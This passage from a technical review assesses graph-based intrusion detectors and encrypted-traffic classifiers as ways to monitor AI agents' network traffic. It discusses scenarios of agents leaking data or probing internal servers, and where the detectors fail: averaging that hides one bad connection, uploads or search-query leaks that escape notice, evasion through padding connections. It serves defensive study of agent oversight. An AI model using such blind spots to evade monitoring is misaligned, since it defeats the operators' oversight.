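That score can be high. If an agent makes n flows to a new destination in step t, then a and s both equal n, and the formula reduces to n(t − 1). A single visit scores 10 in step 11 and 10,000 in step 10,001. The mail-server burst would score only about 600 if it came in step 10,001, after 10,000 ordinary steps. With exact counts, a long-running MIDAS would therefore rank every new website the research agent visits far above a twelvefold burst of connections to the mail server.

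King and Huang (2023) argue in *Euler* that MIDAS can detect only bursts and would struggle to identify individual anomalous connections. Judging by its formula, MIDAS does give single new connections high scores, but it gives the same score to all those made in the same step, so it cannot separate a strange new destination from a routine one.

A variant called MIDAS-R also counts all the flows of each source and each destination, and reports the highest of the three scores. This helps detect the machine that opens SSH connections to forty others in ten minutes, because each pair has only one new flow but the source's count rises sharply. MIDAS-R also lets the current counts fade gradually instead of resetting them, so a burst spread over two steps still shows.

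A burst also makes the next one look more normal, because it raises the total. If the invoice agent also made 60 connections in each of the twelfth and thirteenth steps, its score would fall from 275 to 162 and then to 110. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection in Edge Streams* (2020), an extended version of the MIDAS paper, adds MIDAS-F, a variant meant to keep anomalous edges out of the stored counts. With MIDAS-F, a lasting but legitimate increase probably takes longer to become normal.

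None of these variants accounts for how much data a flow carries. If the invoice agent uploaded the company's document store to the mail server in one connection, MIDAS would count the upload as one more flow.

### Representing a flow by its neighbourhood

Graph neural networks can use byte counts, packet counts and the other numbers in a flow record. They combine the features of each node or edge with those of its neighbours to produce a list of numbers called an embedding. *E-GraphSAGE* (Lo, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) adapted an existing graph neural network to flow records. The original network used node features, but a flow record describes an edge, so *E-GraphSAGE* gave every node the same starting features, a row of ones, and drew all the information from the flows.

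With averaging as the way to combine flows, one round of the calculation is:

```
n_v  = average features of the flows attached to host v
h_v  = relu( W · [ones, n_v] )
z_uv = [h_u, h_v]
```

For each host v, the neural network averages the features of the host's flows, or of a random sample of them. It joins this average to the host's starting features, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights W, and sets any negative numbers to zero (the relu function). Further rounds bring in information from more distant parts of the graph. The embedding of a flow between hosts u and v is the two hosts' embeddings joined end to end.

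For example, an invoice session without a payment has six edges in the example company's traffic table, counting each connection as one edge. These edges send about 0.10 MB each on average. If the agent makes a seventh connection and uploads 5 MB to an unknown server, the session's average rises to about 0.80 MB. The embeddings of all seven edges change because they all include the session node. An analyst would get a strong signal about the session but would still have to work out which connection caused it.

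If the network averages over every flow, all parallel flows between the same two hosts get the same embedding, and one odd flow among a thousand ordinary ones barely changes that embedding. Averaging also discards the number of flows, since forty identical flows have the same average as one. A burst therefore changes the embedding only if it alters the mix of traffic.

Older embedding methods learn a separate vector for each address, so they cannot handle an address that was absent from training. E-GraphSAGE instead learns a rule for combining flows, which works for any host but does not use the host's identity. If the invoice agent made a payment through a bank it had never contacted before, and that bank's server exchanged about as much data as the usual one, the embedding would hardly differ from that of a normal payment.

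### Telling real traffic from shuffled traffic

Lo and colleagues trained E-GraphSAGE as a classifier, using labelled attacks. *Anomal-E* (Caville, Lo and colleagues, 2022) replaced the labels with a self-supervised task, where the correct answers come from the data itself. The model has to distinguish the real graph from a corrupted copy.

They make the copy by shuffling the flow features among the edges while leaving the connections in place. In the example company's graph, a shuffle might put the coding agent's 88 MB of package downloads on the edge between the invoice agent and the payment service. E-GraphSAGE computes embeddings for both graphs. The program then averages the embeddings of the real graph into a summary g, and a second small model, the discriminator, compares each flow's embedding z with it:

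```
D(z, g) = sigmoid( zᵀ · M · g )
```

M is another table of learned weights, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training pushes D towards 1 for real flows and towards 0 for shuffled ones by reducing this loss:

```
loss = −½ · average of [ ln D(real) + ln(1 − D(shuffled)) ]
```

If D is 0.5 for every flow, which amounts to guessing, the loss is 0.69. If D is 0.9 for real flows and 0.2 for shuffled ones, the loss falls to 0.16. To lower the loss, E-GraphSAGE has to learn which kinds of traffic normally occur together at a host.

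In their survey, El Mahdaouy and colleagues caution that self-supervised models of flow sequences depend critically on how the altered examples are made. The same concern applies here. Anomal-E's shuffled graph contains the same connections as the real one, so training gives the model no examples of connections that should not exist.

After training, Caville and colleagues discard the discriminator and pass the embeddings, 256 numbers for each flow, to an ordinary outlier detector, of which they tried four. Isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high scores to flows that become isolated after only a few splits. CBLOF groups the flows into clusters and scores each flow by the size of its cluster and its distance from the nearest cluster. The version of principal component analysis (PCA) they used learns how the numbers vary together in normal traffic and measures deviations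 from that pattern. HBOS draws a histogram for each of the 256 numbers and gives high scores to values that fall in short bars. Because HBOS treats every number separately, it can miss a flow whose values are individually common but rare in combination.

All four can respond to an unusual volume of data or an unusual neighbourhood if the embedding preserves it. Guerra and colleagues object that nothing in the training ensures that the embedding will. E-GraphSAGE is trained to distinguish real traffic from shuffled traffic, and the details useful for that task may differ from those that reveal an attack.

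### Rebuilding normal traffic

In *Self-Supervised Learning of Graph Representations for Network Intrusion Detection*, Guerra and colleagues propose GraphIDS, a detector that trains the embedding and the scoring together. GraphIDS is an autoencoder, a model trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal traffic should rebuild normal traffic well and anything else badly.

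GraphIDS first computes an embedding h for each flow with one round of E-GraphSAGE, so the embedding covers only the immediate neighbourhood. It then shuffles the flows and divides them into windows of up to 512. A Transformer, a neural network that can relate every item in its input to every other, compresses the embeddings in each window to about half their length and rebuilds them. During training, GraphIDS blocks a random 15% of the links between flows so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. The score is the squared difference between the embedding and its rebuilt version ĥ:

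```
score = ‖h − ĥ‖²
```

In a simplified example with three-number embeddings, if GraphIDS rebuilds (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) as (0.7, 0.1, 0.3), the score is 0.1² = 0.01. If it rebuilds another flow's embedding, (0.8, 0.9, 0.3), as (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which is closer to the traffic it was trained on, the score is 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37.

Because both parts are trained on the same error, the model could in principle learn to give every flow nearly the same embedding, which would be easy to rebuild but useless for detection. Guerra and colleagues stop training when the model no longer improves at finding labelled attacks in a separate set of data, which would probably expose this failure. An operator without labelled attacks could not run that check.

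Unusual volume raises the score more directly in GraphIDS than in some other detectors. GraphIDS scales each feature so that its range in the training data runs from 0 to 1, and caps scaled values at 10. An upload ten times larger than any in training therefore stands out clearly, but one a thousand times larger stands out no more than that. Unusual neighbourhoods and unusual mixtures of flows within a window can also raise the score. GraphIDS can process hosts that were absent from training, but as long as it identifies hosts only by their traffic, a new destination does not raise the score by itself.

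The windows may suit agents less well than ordinary networks. Sessions in Li and colleagues' recordings averaged 89 two-way flows. In a graph of many sessions, a shuffled window could hold only a few flows from any one of them, so the model would rarely be able to score a session as a whole. Shuffling also removes the order of events. An agent that uploads data before downloading a file leaves the same set of flows as one that downloads the file first.

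Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that GraphIDS has less context when it monitors a single host. An agent recorded in its own container is close to this case, since its graph is a star in which each destination has only one neighbour. Joining the graphs of many sessions would give the destinations more neighbours, but each session would make up a smaller share of a window.

*AutoGraphAD* (Anyfantis and Barlet-Ros, 2025) also scores flows by how badly a model reconstructs them, but it makes each flow a node, linked to nodes for the two IP addresses it connects. The flow nodes hold the features from the flow records, while the address nodes hold only placeholder values. Two parallel flows can therefore have different embeddings, which avoids one weakness of E-GraphSAGE. Each graph covers 180 seconds.

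AutoGraphAD is a variational autoencoder. Instead of one fixed embedding, it gives each node a range of possible ones, described by a mean μ and a spread σ for every number, and draws a sample from that range. It then tries to rebuild both the flow's features and the links between flows and addresses. The score combines three quantities:

```
score = α · feature error + β · structure error + γ · KL
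```

The feature error rises when the flow's own numbers are unusual, and the structure error rises when its links are hard to rebuild. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the node's range lies from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For each number in the embedding, with mean μ and spread σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is 0 for a number that matches the curve and 2 for one with a mean of 2 and a spread of 1. Anyfantis and Barlet-Ros rescale the three terms so that none dominates, and the weights α, β and γ let an operator emphasise one kind of departure.

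AutoGraphAD's data preparation can hide large transfers because it divides each flow's continuous features by the flow's overall magnitude, which preserves proportions but not size. The SSH login in the opening example had 20 packets and 4,249 bytes. If those were the only two features, a transfer of 2,000 packets and 424,900 bytes would look identical to it. AutoGraphAD also scores each three-minute period separately, so a slow leak over several hours would have to look odd within one of those periods. Every address node has the same placeholder values, so a new address raises the score only if its traffic or links are unusual.

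### Predicting which connections will occur

Link prediction makes it easier to catch the invoice agent's connection to the bank it had never contacted before. *Temporal Link Prediction* (2022), a review, describes the method's use in intrusion detection. A model uses past snapshots of the graph to estimate how likely each pair of hosts is to connect in the next one. A connection that occurs despite a low probability is an anomaly.

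King and Huang's Euler is one such model. Their conference paper of 2022, *EULER*, applies it mainly to login records, where an edge means that one computer authenticated with another, but the same steps work for flows. Euler divides the records into snapshots of half an hour. A graph neural network embeds the hosts in each snapshot. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier inputs forward, then reads the sequence of embeddings and gives each host u an updated one, z_u, that reflects its history. The probability of an edge between u and v comes from multiplying their embeddings number by number and adding up the results:

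```
P(edge) = sigmoid( z_u · z_v )
surprise = −ln P(edge)
```

If the sum is 3, the probability is 95% and the surprise is 0.05. If it is −5, the probability is 0.7% and the surprise is 5.0. King and Huang use the probability itself, but the surprise ranks the edges the same way and, like the other scores here, is higher for stranger events.

Euler learns to give high probabilities to connections that occurred and low probabilities to randomly chosen pairs of nodes that did not connect. Anomal-E does not train on such unconnected pairs. Euler's sample contains only a small fraction of the pairs that never connect, so its probabilities are probably too high to take literally, but they are still useful for ranking connections.

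King and Huang illustrate the value of history with a user called Bob. Normally, Bob's computer contacts a shared drive in the period after each login, and at no other time. One day it contacts the drive although Bob hasn't logged in. The missing login makes the connection suspicious, but a static graph contains the same edge between computer and drive as always, and the flow itself may look normal.

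The invoice agent has a similar pattern, since a payment should follow a check of the supplier register. But Euler could learn this pattern only from a graph of session nodes, with snapshots short enough that the check falls in an earlier snapshot than the payment.

King and Huang train Euler in two modes. The link detector is trained to reconstruct the current snapshot from part of it, which suits investigations after the fact. The link predictor uses only earlier snapshots, so it can score each new connection as it happens. An operator would need the predictor for early warning.

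Euler gives a new edge between familiar hosts a higher anomaly score if the edge is unlikely given their past connections. The score also depends on the hosts' neighbours, because hosts with similar connections tend to get similar embeddings. In these tests, Euler uses the number of logins as an edge weight but does not use byte counts, and it predicts only whether an edge exists. A burst of logins or a huge upload on a familiar edge therefore does little to raise that edge's score.

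New hosts are harder to score. Euler starts with a fixed list of hosts and gives each its own identifying input. A host outside the list has no learned weights, so the model has no sound basis for predicting its connections. An operator would have to either set a rule, such as treating every new host as suspicious, or describe hosts by type instead of identity.

New hosts and connections are common even in ordinary networks. *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation* (2020) used 56 days of data from Los Alamos National Laboratory's network for training and 25 days for testing. About 11,400 of the roughly 76,000 different links between users and destination computers in the test period (15%) had not occurred during training. The test period also had 534 new users and 1,246 new destination computers.

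If each session is a node, every new invoice session would be a host missing from Euler's training data. One fix would be to give all invoice sessions the same input, so that a new session inherits what the model learned from earlier ones, while destinations keep their own identities. E-GraphSAGE, by contrast, handles new sessions easily but does not use the names of destinations. A detector for agents should probably combine the two approaches, though there appears to be no published test of this on agent traffic.

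*CyberGFM* (2026) also detects lateral movement through link prediction, but borrows its training method from language models. It treats random walks through the graph as sentences, with hosts and edge features as the words, and the model learns to fill in hidden words. This lets link prediction use flow features, but because the words include host identities, the model probably still has difficulty with new hosts.

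### Scoring two new destinations

A much simpler link-probability model shows why the same event can mean different things for different agents. For each agent, it counts all past connections (n) and those that went to a destination the agent had never contacted before (k). It then estimates the probability that the next connection will go to a new destination:

```
P(new) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)
```

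The added 1 and 2 keep the probability above zero for an agent that has never contacted anything new.

Suppose the company has 100 hours of traffic like the hour in its table. The invoice agent has made 25,200 connections, all to its six usual destinations, so its probability of a new destination is 1 in 25,202 and the surprise is 10.1. Suppose also that 4,000 of the research agent's 7,900 connections were first visits to a site. Its probability of a new destination is 4,001 in 7,902, or about 51%, and the surprise is 0.7. MIDAS would give both agents the same score for a single flow to a new destination in the same step.

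The model correctly singles out the invoice agent's new destination, but for that agent it adds little to the simple rule that King and Huang use as a baseline, which flags every connection that did not occur in the training data. The research agent is harder to monitor. A server that collects stolen data would score 0.7 if the agent had never contacted it before, the same as a trade journal.

More information about destinations would help. Suppose only 3 of the research agent's 4,000 first visits were to file-upload services. If the model counted these separately, the probability of another such visit would be 4 in 7,902, and the surprise would be 7.6. But the company would need a reliable list of these services. A legitimate request to fetch a supplier's catalogue from one would get the same high score, and the stolen-data server would still score low if it were not on the list.

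### What "unsupervised" means

Researchers use "unsupervised" for detectors that depend on labels to different degrees. In the strictest sense, the method uses no labels. In a looser sense, the model trains only on benign traffic, even if labels were needed to remove the attacks. In the loosest sense, the model trains without labels, but researchers tune it using labelled attacks.

| Method | Attacks removed before training | Attack labels used for tuning |
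|---|---|---|
| MIDAS | no | none needed for the score |
| Anomal-E | in some experiments | outlier detector and its settings |
| GraphIDS | yes | settings, stopping point and threshold |
| AutoGraphAD | in some experiments | weights in the score |
| Euler | yes, training ends before the first attack | none needed for the cutoff |

MIDAS starts scoring with an empty memory and uses the connections recorded so far as its profile of normal activity. This makes it easy to deploy, but a harmful connection present from the start counts as normal.

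Caville and colleagues trained Anomal-E both on clean data and on data in which about 4% of the flows were attacks. Anyfantis and Barlet-Ros likewise trained AutoGraphAD with and without attacks. Training on data that contains attacks is closer to the situation of an operator who cannot be sure that a recording is clean. Although AutoGraphAD's training needs no labels, Anyfantis and Barlet-Ros used labels to choose the weights of the three terms in the score, so an operator without labels would have to find the weights another way.

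Labels can also leak into the features during data preparation. Caville and colleagues report using target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a protocol, with the average value of some target variable. Guerra and colleagues examined the public code and found that the target was the attack label. If 30% of the training flows that use a protocol are attacks, the encoding gives that protocol the value 0.3, so the supposedly unlabelled features contain information about the labels. The code also selected the outlier detector and its settings by their results on the test data. When Guerra and colleagues tested Anomal-E, they removed the encoding and made these choices on separate validation data.

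GraphIDS learns to reconstruct traffic without labels, but building its benign-only training set requires attack labels. Guerra and colleagues also use labelled validation data for tuning, and they leave setting the threshold without labelled attacks to future research.

King and Huang train Euler only on the period before the first known attack. That date is easy to find in a dataset with documented attacks, but not in a live network. They don't need labelled attacks to set Euler's score cutoff, though, because they set it by comparing real connections with randomly chosen pairs of nodes.

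The example company probably has no recordings of its agents misbehaving. It could approximate benign-only training by checking a few weeks of sessions by hand, which is realistic for the invoice agent but laborious for the research agent. For tuning, it could stage incidents, for example by instructing a test agent to upload a dummy file to an outside server. The tuned detector would be best at finding incidents that resemble the staged ones, and tuning might not help it find a leak that travels through search queries to the model provider.

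## How well flow-graph detectors perform in tests

Published scores for flow-graph detectors come from ordinary networks, mostly testbeds, which researchers build so they can attack them. The best scores are close to perfect, but they can fall sharply, sometimes almost to the level of guessing, when researchers change the dataset or how they prepare it.

### The GraphIDS comparison

In *Self-Supervised Learning of Graph Representations for Network Intrusion Detection*, Guerra and colleagues compared GraphIDS with Anomal-E and other detectors on two public datasets: UNSW-NB15, from the 44-host network mentioned earlier, and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, from the much larger one. They used two releases of flow records that other researchers had recomputed from the original packet captures. Version 3 has ten more timing features than version 2 and groups packets into flows somewhat differently.

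They randomly split the flows into training (80%), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets, with the same mix of attack types in each, and then deleted the attacks from the training set. For CSE-CIC-IDS2018 they used only a fifth of the flows, because Anomal-E could not handle the full graph on their hardware. The table gives the PR-AUC on the test set, averaged over several runs.

| Detector | UNSW-NB15 v3 | IDS2018 v3 | UNSW-NB15 v2 | IDS2018 v2 |
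|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Guessing (share of attacks) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| CBLOF on plain flow records | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Anomal-E | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| GraphIDS without the graph | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GraphIDS with a simple autoencoder | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| GraphIDS | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

GraphIDS scores 0.9998 on version 3 of the small network and 0.88 on the larger one, mainly because it misses many of the larger network's attacks labelled "Infiltration". In these attacks, a malicious file arrives by email and then scans the internal network. Guerra and colleagues say this closely resembles normal traffic. An AI agent that quietly looked around a company's internal servers might be just as hard to detect.

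Anomal-E scores 0.90 on the small network but 0.26 on the large one, which is about twice the score for guessing. It scores 0.93 on version 2 of the large dataset. Both versions describe the same packets, so the change in how software summarised them seems to have been enough to cause the difference. Guerra and colleagues caution that the features and the grouping of packets changed together, so the effect of each is unknown.

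### How much the graph adds

The two reduced versions of GraphIDS in the table help show which parts its performance depends on. Removing the graph, so that the Transformer reads plain flow records, lowers the PR-AUC by 0.14 to 0.21 on three datasets but hardly changes it on version 3 of the small network. Keeping the graph but replacing the Transformer with a simple autoencoder changes the score by less than 0.04, which is within the variation between runs.

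In GraphIDS, the graph contributes more than the Transformer, but the model uses only each flow's immediate neighbourhood. When Guerra and colleagues included neighbours two or three steps away, they found no consistent gain, and the model took up to three times as long to run. Giving the model the order of the flows also made little difference. A simple table of each host's average traffic might therefore provide much of the same benefit, though they did not test one.

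Caville and colleagues had earlier found a similar benefit from graph context. They ran the same four outlier detectors on plain flow records and on Anomal-E's embeddings, and compared the results by macro F1. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless flows, where F1 combines precision and recall. With clean training data, the best macro F1 on version 2 of UNSW-NB15 rose from 0.71 with plain records to 0.88 with embeddings. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018 it rose from 0.87 to 0.95.

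### Labels behind the scores

Guerra and colleagues tuned GraphIDS separately for each dataset on the labelled validation set. That set is a random tenth of the same traffic, so it contains the same kinds of attacks as the test set, often from the same campaign. An operator with no labelled attacks should expect a lower score.

Even a threshold chosen with labeled data can work poorly on new data. On version 3 of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, GraphIDS without the graph ranks attacks fairly well, with a PR-AUC of 0.74. But its macro F1 on the test data is only 0.47 at the threshold that worked best on the validation data, about the same as a detector that never flags anything.

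Correcting the misuse of labels in Anomal-E's public code had little effect on the version 2 data. Guerra and colleagues' corrected runs reached a macro F1 of 0.92 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.94 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, compared with 0.88 and 0.95 in the original paper. The comparison is rough because the samples and splits differ, but leaked labels probably do not explain most of Anomal-E's original performance.

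When Caville and colleagues left attacks in the training data, the best macro F1 on UNSW-NB15 rose from 0.88 to 0.92. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the score with the CBLOF outlier detector stayed at 0.94, but with isolation forest it fell from 0.95 to 0.81. This is mildly encouraging for operators who cannot clean their data, though the settings behind these results were chosen using the test set.

### Random and time-ordered splits

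Guerra and colleagues trained and tested GraphIDS on a random split of flows from the same period, so the network had no time to change between training and testing. But an operator has to learn what is normal in one week and apply it in the next. They chose the random split to match Anomal-E's protocol. They acknowledge that GraphIDS assumes fairly stable network behaviour, that an abrupt change could cause more false positives and missed attacks, and that testing it on later traffic remains future work.

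Random splitting also thins the graph. The test graph for CSE-CIC-IDS2018 holds a tenth of a one-fifth sample, or 2% of all flows. If an intruder opened SSH connections to forty machines, on average fewer than one of those connections would appear in it. Attacks that produce many thousands of flows would still appear, so the test probably provides little evidence of how well a detector finds short attacks that produce few flows.

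El Mahdaouy and colleagues report that detectors do substantially worse when researchers split the data by time, test on a different network or use a realistic share of attacks. *Expectations Versus Reality* (2024) compared detectors across five datasets because a detector's results on its developers' own dataset may not generalise to others. Attacks make up 4% to 13% of the flows in Guerra and colleagues' datasets, probably far more than on most working networks, and this raises the PR-AUC.

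### Faults in the datasets

CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains ten days of generated traffic. According to *ST-GAT* (2026), 50 machines attacked a mock organisation with 420 machines and 30 servers, and the dataset has labelling errors as well as faults from the program that computed its flow features. The NetFlow versions were rebuilt from the packets without that program, but they may have inherited wrong labels. If an attack is mislabelled as benign in the training set, an anomaly detector learns it as part of the normal profile. If the error is in the test set, a correct alert counts as a false positive.

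Its predecessor, CIC-IDS2017, has similar faults, and researchers have published corrected versions. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) used a corrected version and also removed duplicate flows and flows with conflicting labels. That left about 1.4 million harmless flows and 172,000 from denial-of-service attacks, but only 36 from infiltration and 11 from Heartbleed, an attack that steals data from a server's memory. The last two groups were too small to use. A high overall score on such data mostly reflects how well a detector finds attacks that produce many flows. Detecting data theft matters more for monitoring agents but hardly affects the score.

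El Mahdaouy and colleagues also criticise the artificial separation in time between harmless and malicious traffic in these datasets. A model can exploit regularities like this without learning anything about attacks. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites evidence that decision trees trained on several such datasets rely on incidental details like port numbers and subnets.

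Tests that use dedicated attack machines may also exaggerate the value of the graph. If a machine does little except attack, most of the flows around each attack are attacks too, and averaging over them makes each one easier to recognise. A misbehaving AI agent would use the same address for its legitimate work, so a single bad connection would be surrounded by normal ones, and the same averaging could hide it.

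### Tests on enterprise networks

*A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhao and Hassan, 2026) re-ran five detectors on four datasets, using time-ordered splits. LANL covers 58 days at Los Alamos National Laboratory and includes attacks by a red team, meaning people hired to act as real intruders would. OpTC records a red team in a simulated company over eight days. Campus is a 101-day recording from a large organisation's internet gateway, to which researchers added scripted attacks. The fourth dataset is a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. Zhao and Hassan used logins as edges for LANL and events between hosts for OpTC, so the tests on these two datasets are not strictly tests of flow records.

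The detectors are Anomal-E, Euler, Pikachu, VGRNN and Argus. Pikachu learns from random walks through the graph over time, VGRNN is a general model of changing graphs, and Argus adds flow features to a design similar to Euler's. Zhao and Hassan also built GIDS-Lite, a deliberately simple control with no neural network. It describes each connection by facts such as how often and how recently the two hosts have been in contact and how many neighbours they share. It then uses PCA to measure how far the connection departs from the usual pattern.

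| PR-AUC | Campus | LANL | OpTC | CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anomal-E | 0.048 | not run | not run | 0.605 |
| Euler | 0.004 | 0.423 | 0.133 | below 0.001 |
| Argus | 0.017 | 0.104 | 0.521 | below 0.001 |
| Pikachu | 0.915 | 0.059 | 0.987 | 0.808 |
| VGRNN | 0.445 | 0.620 | 0.935 | 0.280 |
| GIDS-Lite | 0.322 | 0.510 | 0.993 | 0.980 |

No detector does well on every dataset. Pikachu is the best on Campus but the worst on LANL. Anomal-E flagged every connection on Campus, and Zhao and Hassan could not run it on LANL or OpTC because those records lack the flow features it needs. Euler's result on LANL is more useful because, at its chosen threshold, it flagged at least one event in 65% of the red team's campaigns, and about half of its alerts were correct.

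GIDS-Lite has the highest PR-AUC in the table on two of the four datasets, OpTC and CIC-IDS2017, but this is weak evidence that it beats the other detectors, because they were not all tested on the same mix of attacks and normal connections. In GIDS-Lite's OpTC test data, 97.6% of the connections are attacks, so even the worst possible ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.91. Euler's 0.133 must therefore come from data with a different mix. The same problem affects CIC-IDS2017, where 30% of the connections in GIDS-Lite's test data are attacks and the lowest possible PR-AUC would be about 0.17.

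GIDS-Lite's results on LANL and Campus still suggest that a record of who has contacted whom is useful even without a neural network or byte counts. GIDS-Lite is also fast, taking under two minutes on CIC-IDS2017, while Pikachu took 17 hours on its slowest dataset. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for detecting intrusions from the logs of individual computers, where a lightweight detector, Velox, matches or beats more complex ones on many datasets.

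PR-AUC can also hide poor recall at the false-positive rates an operator could tolerate. When Zhao and Hassan limited GIDS-Lite to a false-positive rate of 1%, its recall was 94% on CIC-IDS2017, 62% on LANL, 9% on Campus and zero on OpTC. At 0.1%, recall was 34% on LANL and below 4% on the other three.

### Small choices with large effects

Zhao and Hassan also varied the steps around the detectors. When they changed only the length of the time window, PR-AUC differed by an average of 38% between the best and worst settings. Argus's PR-AUC on OpTC fell from 0.76 with six-minute windows to 0.03 with windows of two and a half hours. No length suited every detector, and the best length for a given detector differed between datasets.

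Preparing the data the same way for every detector also changed scores substantially. VGRNN's PR-AUC on LANL rose from 0.002 to 0.62, while Anomal-E's on CIC-IDS2017 fell from 0.88 to 0.61. If a table takes each detector's score from its own paper, the differences between scores may therefore come mostly from how the data was prepared.

Results also depended heavily on how the threshold was set. Euler sets its threshold from a random sample of training events, and its recall on Campus varied by 70 percentage points across ten runs. Pikachu's published method picks the threshold using labelled test data. When Zhao and Hassan fixed the threshold in advance, Pikachu went from detecting 60% of LANL campaigns to detecting none.

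Speed also matters for early warning. In a simulated live stream, every detector had to collect a batch or a full window of events before it could score any of them. The median wait was 40 minutes. Zhao and Hassan also showed that an attacker with full knowledge of some of these detectors could hide attacks by adding a few harmless-looking connections.

### The case for testbeds

Researchers keep using testbeds partly because they have few alternatives. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) note in *Network Intrusion Datasets* that the shortage of data has long been a major obstacle in this field. Nobody can be sure which flows on a working network are harmless. In a testbed, researchers know which attacks they launched and when, even if they sometimes mislabel the flows.

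A testbed can also allow a fair comparison of methods even if it does not resemble any real network. *Jev-IDS* (2026) argues that NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a 1999 dataset, is useful for controlled comparison, and does not claim that its traffic represents current networks. *GreenNIDS* (2026) points out that a common format also helps. The NetFlow versions of datasets from different sources all represent traffic the same way, so researchers can run one detector on all of them without redesigning its inputs.

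Guerra and colleagues ran a test without the graph and kept nearly everything else the same, so the drop in PR-AUC shows that the graph helped on that data. The test cannot show whether the graph would help as much on a network where attackers share machines with legitimate users.

*SoK: Reshaping Research on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a 2026 review, criticises the field for evaluations that include no experiment in a real or even synthetic network. It also points out that security staff work from high-level reports, not individual flagged samples. A detector that flags 500 flows from one attack may score well per flow, but the person reading the report sees a single finding. Zhao and Hassan's count of detected campaigns is closer to what that person needs.

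### Expectations for a new kind of traffic

These scores don't predict how well the detectors will do on traffic they haven't been tested on. Anomal-E's score dropped from 0.93 to 0.26 on new summaries of the same packets, so its score on an agent's traffic could be almost anything. The tests do support trying the method, since graph context helped in most of the controlled comparisons and Euler found most of a human red team's campaigns on a real network.

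These results also suggest how the example company should run its own trial. It should start with a simple detector, such as a list of known destinations or a model like GIDS-Lite, and adopt a neural network only if the neural network finds more staged incidents at the same false-positive rate. The test traffic should come from later weeks than the training traffic, and the company should fix the time window and threshold before looking at the test traffic. The staged incidents should run inside otherwise normal sessions, because incidents run from a separate attack machine would be too easy to find.

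The Los Alamos data, the most realistic of these datasets, is still a poor match for the research agent, because most of its links had already appeared in the training period, while most of the agent's links would be new every day.

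## What encrypted traffic reveals about an agent's work

Several groups have recorded the encrypted traffic of AI agents and trained classifiers on it. None of them tested the flow-graph detectors described above, but their results show which parts of an agent's activity leave a trace that a detector could use.

### The ANT dataset

Li and colleagues published their recordings as a dataset called ANT, which has 3,114 sessions, 276,417 two-way flows and 104 GB of traffic. They ran Claude Code with three models, and OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code with one model each.

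The sessions cover 20 tasks grouped into five scenarios. Seventeen are harmless tasks from public benchmarks. They involve writing code and analysing data, answering general questions, assessing scientific evidence, and operating applications such as web shops and calendars. In the other three, which are malicious, the agent writes code for known attack techniques, tries to run code that escapes a sandbox, or breaks into Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop for security training. Li and colleagues left out sessions in which the agent simply refused.

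All the malicious sessions therefore involve a person misusing an agent. None shows an agent departing from a harmless assignment, which is probably the greater worry for a company that runs its own agents.

Li and colleagues used the session logs to divide the packets into steps, then had a language model describe each step in a few words. This produced 3,295 different descriptions, which they clustered into 47 groups, such as "search", "code creation" and "SQL injection". There are 40,049 labelled steps in all.

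Li and colleagues used the labels to train and test 13 existing classifiers. Five were designed for general encrypted traffic, and they classify each flow separately before combining the results into one label for the session. The other eight come from website fingerprinting, which tries to identify the site a person is visiting through an encrypted connection. These use the sequence of packets in the whole session. All 13 had access to packet headers, sizes, directions and timing, but the researchers masked the addresses.

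### High accuracy, missed attacks

The first test was to tell malicious sessions from harmless ones. All 13 classifiers had an accuracy above 0.90, but seven detected fewer than half of the malicious sessions. The test set had 189 harmless sessions and only 20 malicious ones, so a program that labeled every session harmless would have an accuracy of 189/209, or 0.904. The table compares that program with seven of the classifiers, using counts calculated from the published rates.

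| Classifier | Judges | Accuracy | Malicious sessions found (of 20) | Harmless sessions flagged (of 189) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calling everything harmless | nothing | 0.904 | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | whole session | 0.904 | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | single flows | 0.923 | 4 | 0 |
| YaTC | single flows | 0.928 | 5 | 0 |
| NetMamba | single flows | 0.928 | 5 | 0 |
| TFusion | single flows | 0.933 | 6 | 0 |
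| TrafficFormer | single flows | 0.933 | 6 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | whole session | 0.976 | 17 | 2 |

AWF has the same accuracy as the program that never raises an alert, because it raised three correct alerts and three false ones. The best classifier, Tik-Tok, is not in the table. Its accuracy of 0.981 means it made four mistakes, so it found at least 16 of the 20 malicious sessions.

These figures are rough because there were so few malicious sessions. Deep Fingerprinting detected 17 out of 20, which is consistent with a true recall of about 62% to 97%. Malicious sessions are also much more common here than they would probably be at a company. In the first section's example, where 20 of 10,000 sessions were harmful, Deep Fingerprinting's rates would give a precision of about 14%.

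FlowLens uses the input closest to a flow record, namely the number of packets, number of bytes, duration and median gap between packets for each flow. Although it was trained on labelled attacks, it found only four malicious sessions. Deep Fingerprinting and Tik-Tok read up to 5,000 individual packets per session, a level of detail that flow records do not keep.

### Harm through connections and harm in content

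YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer each detected five or six sessions, all of them break-ins at the web shop. They detected nearly all of the break-ins, but none of the sessions in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox.

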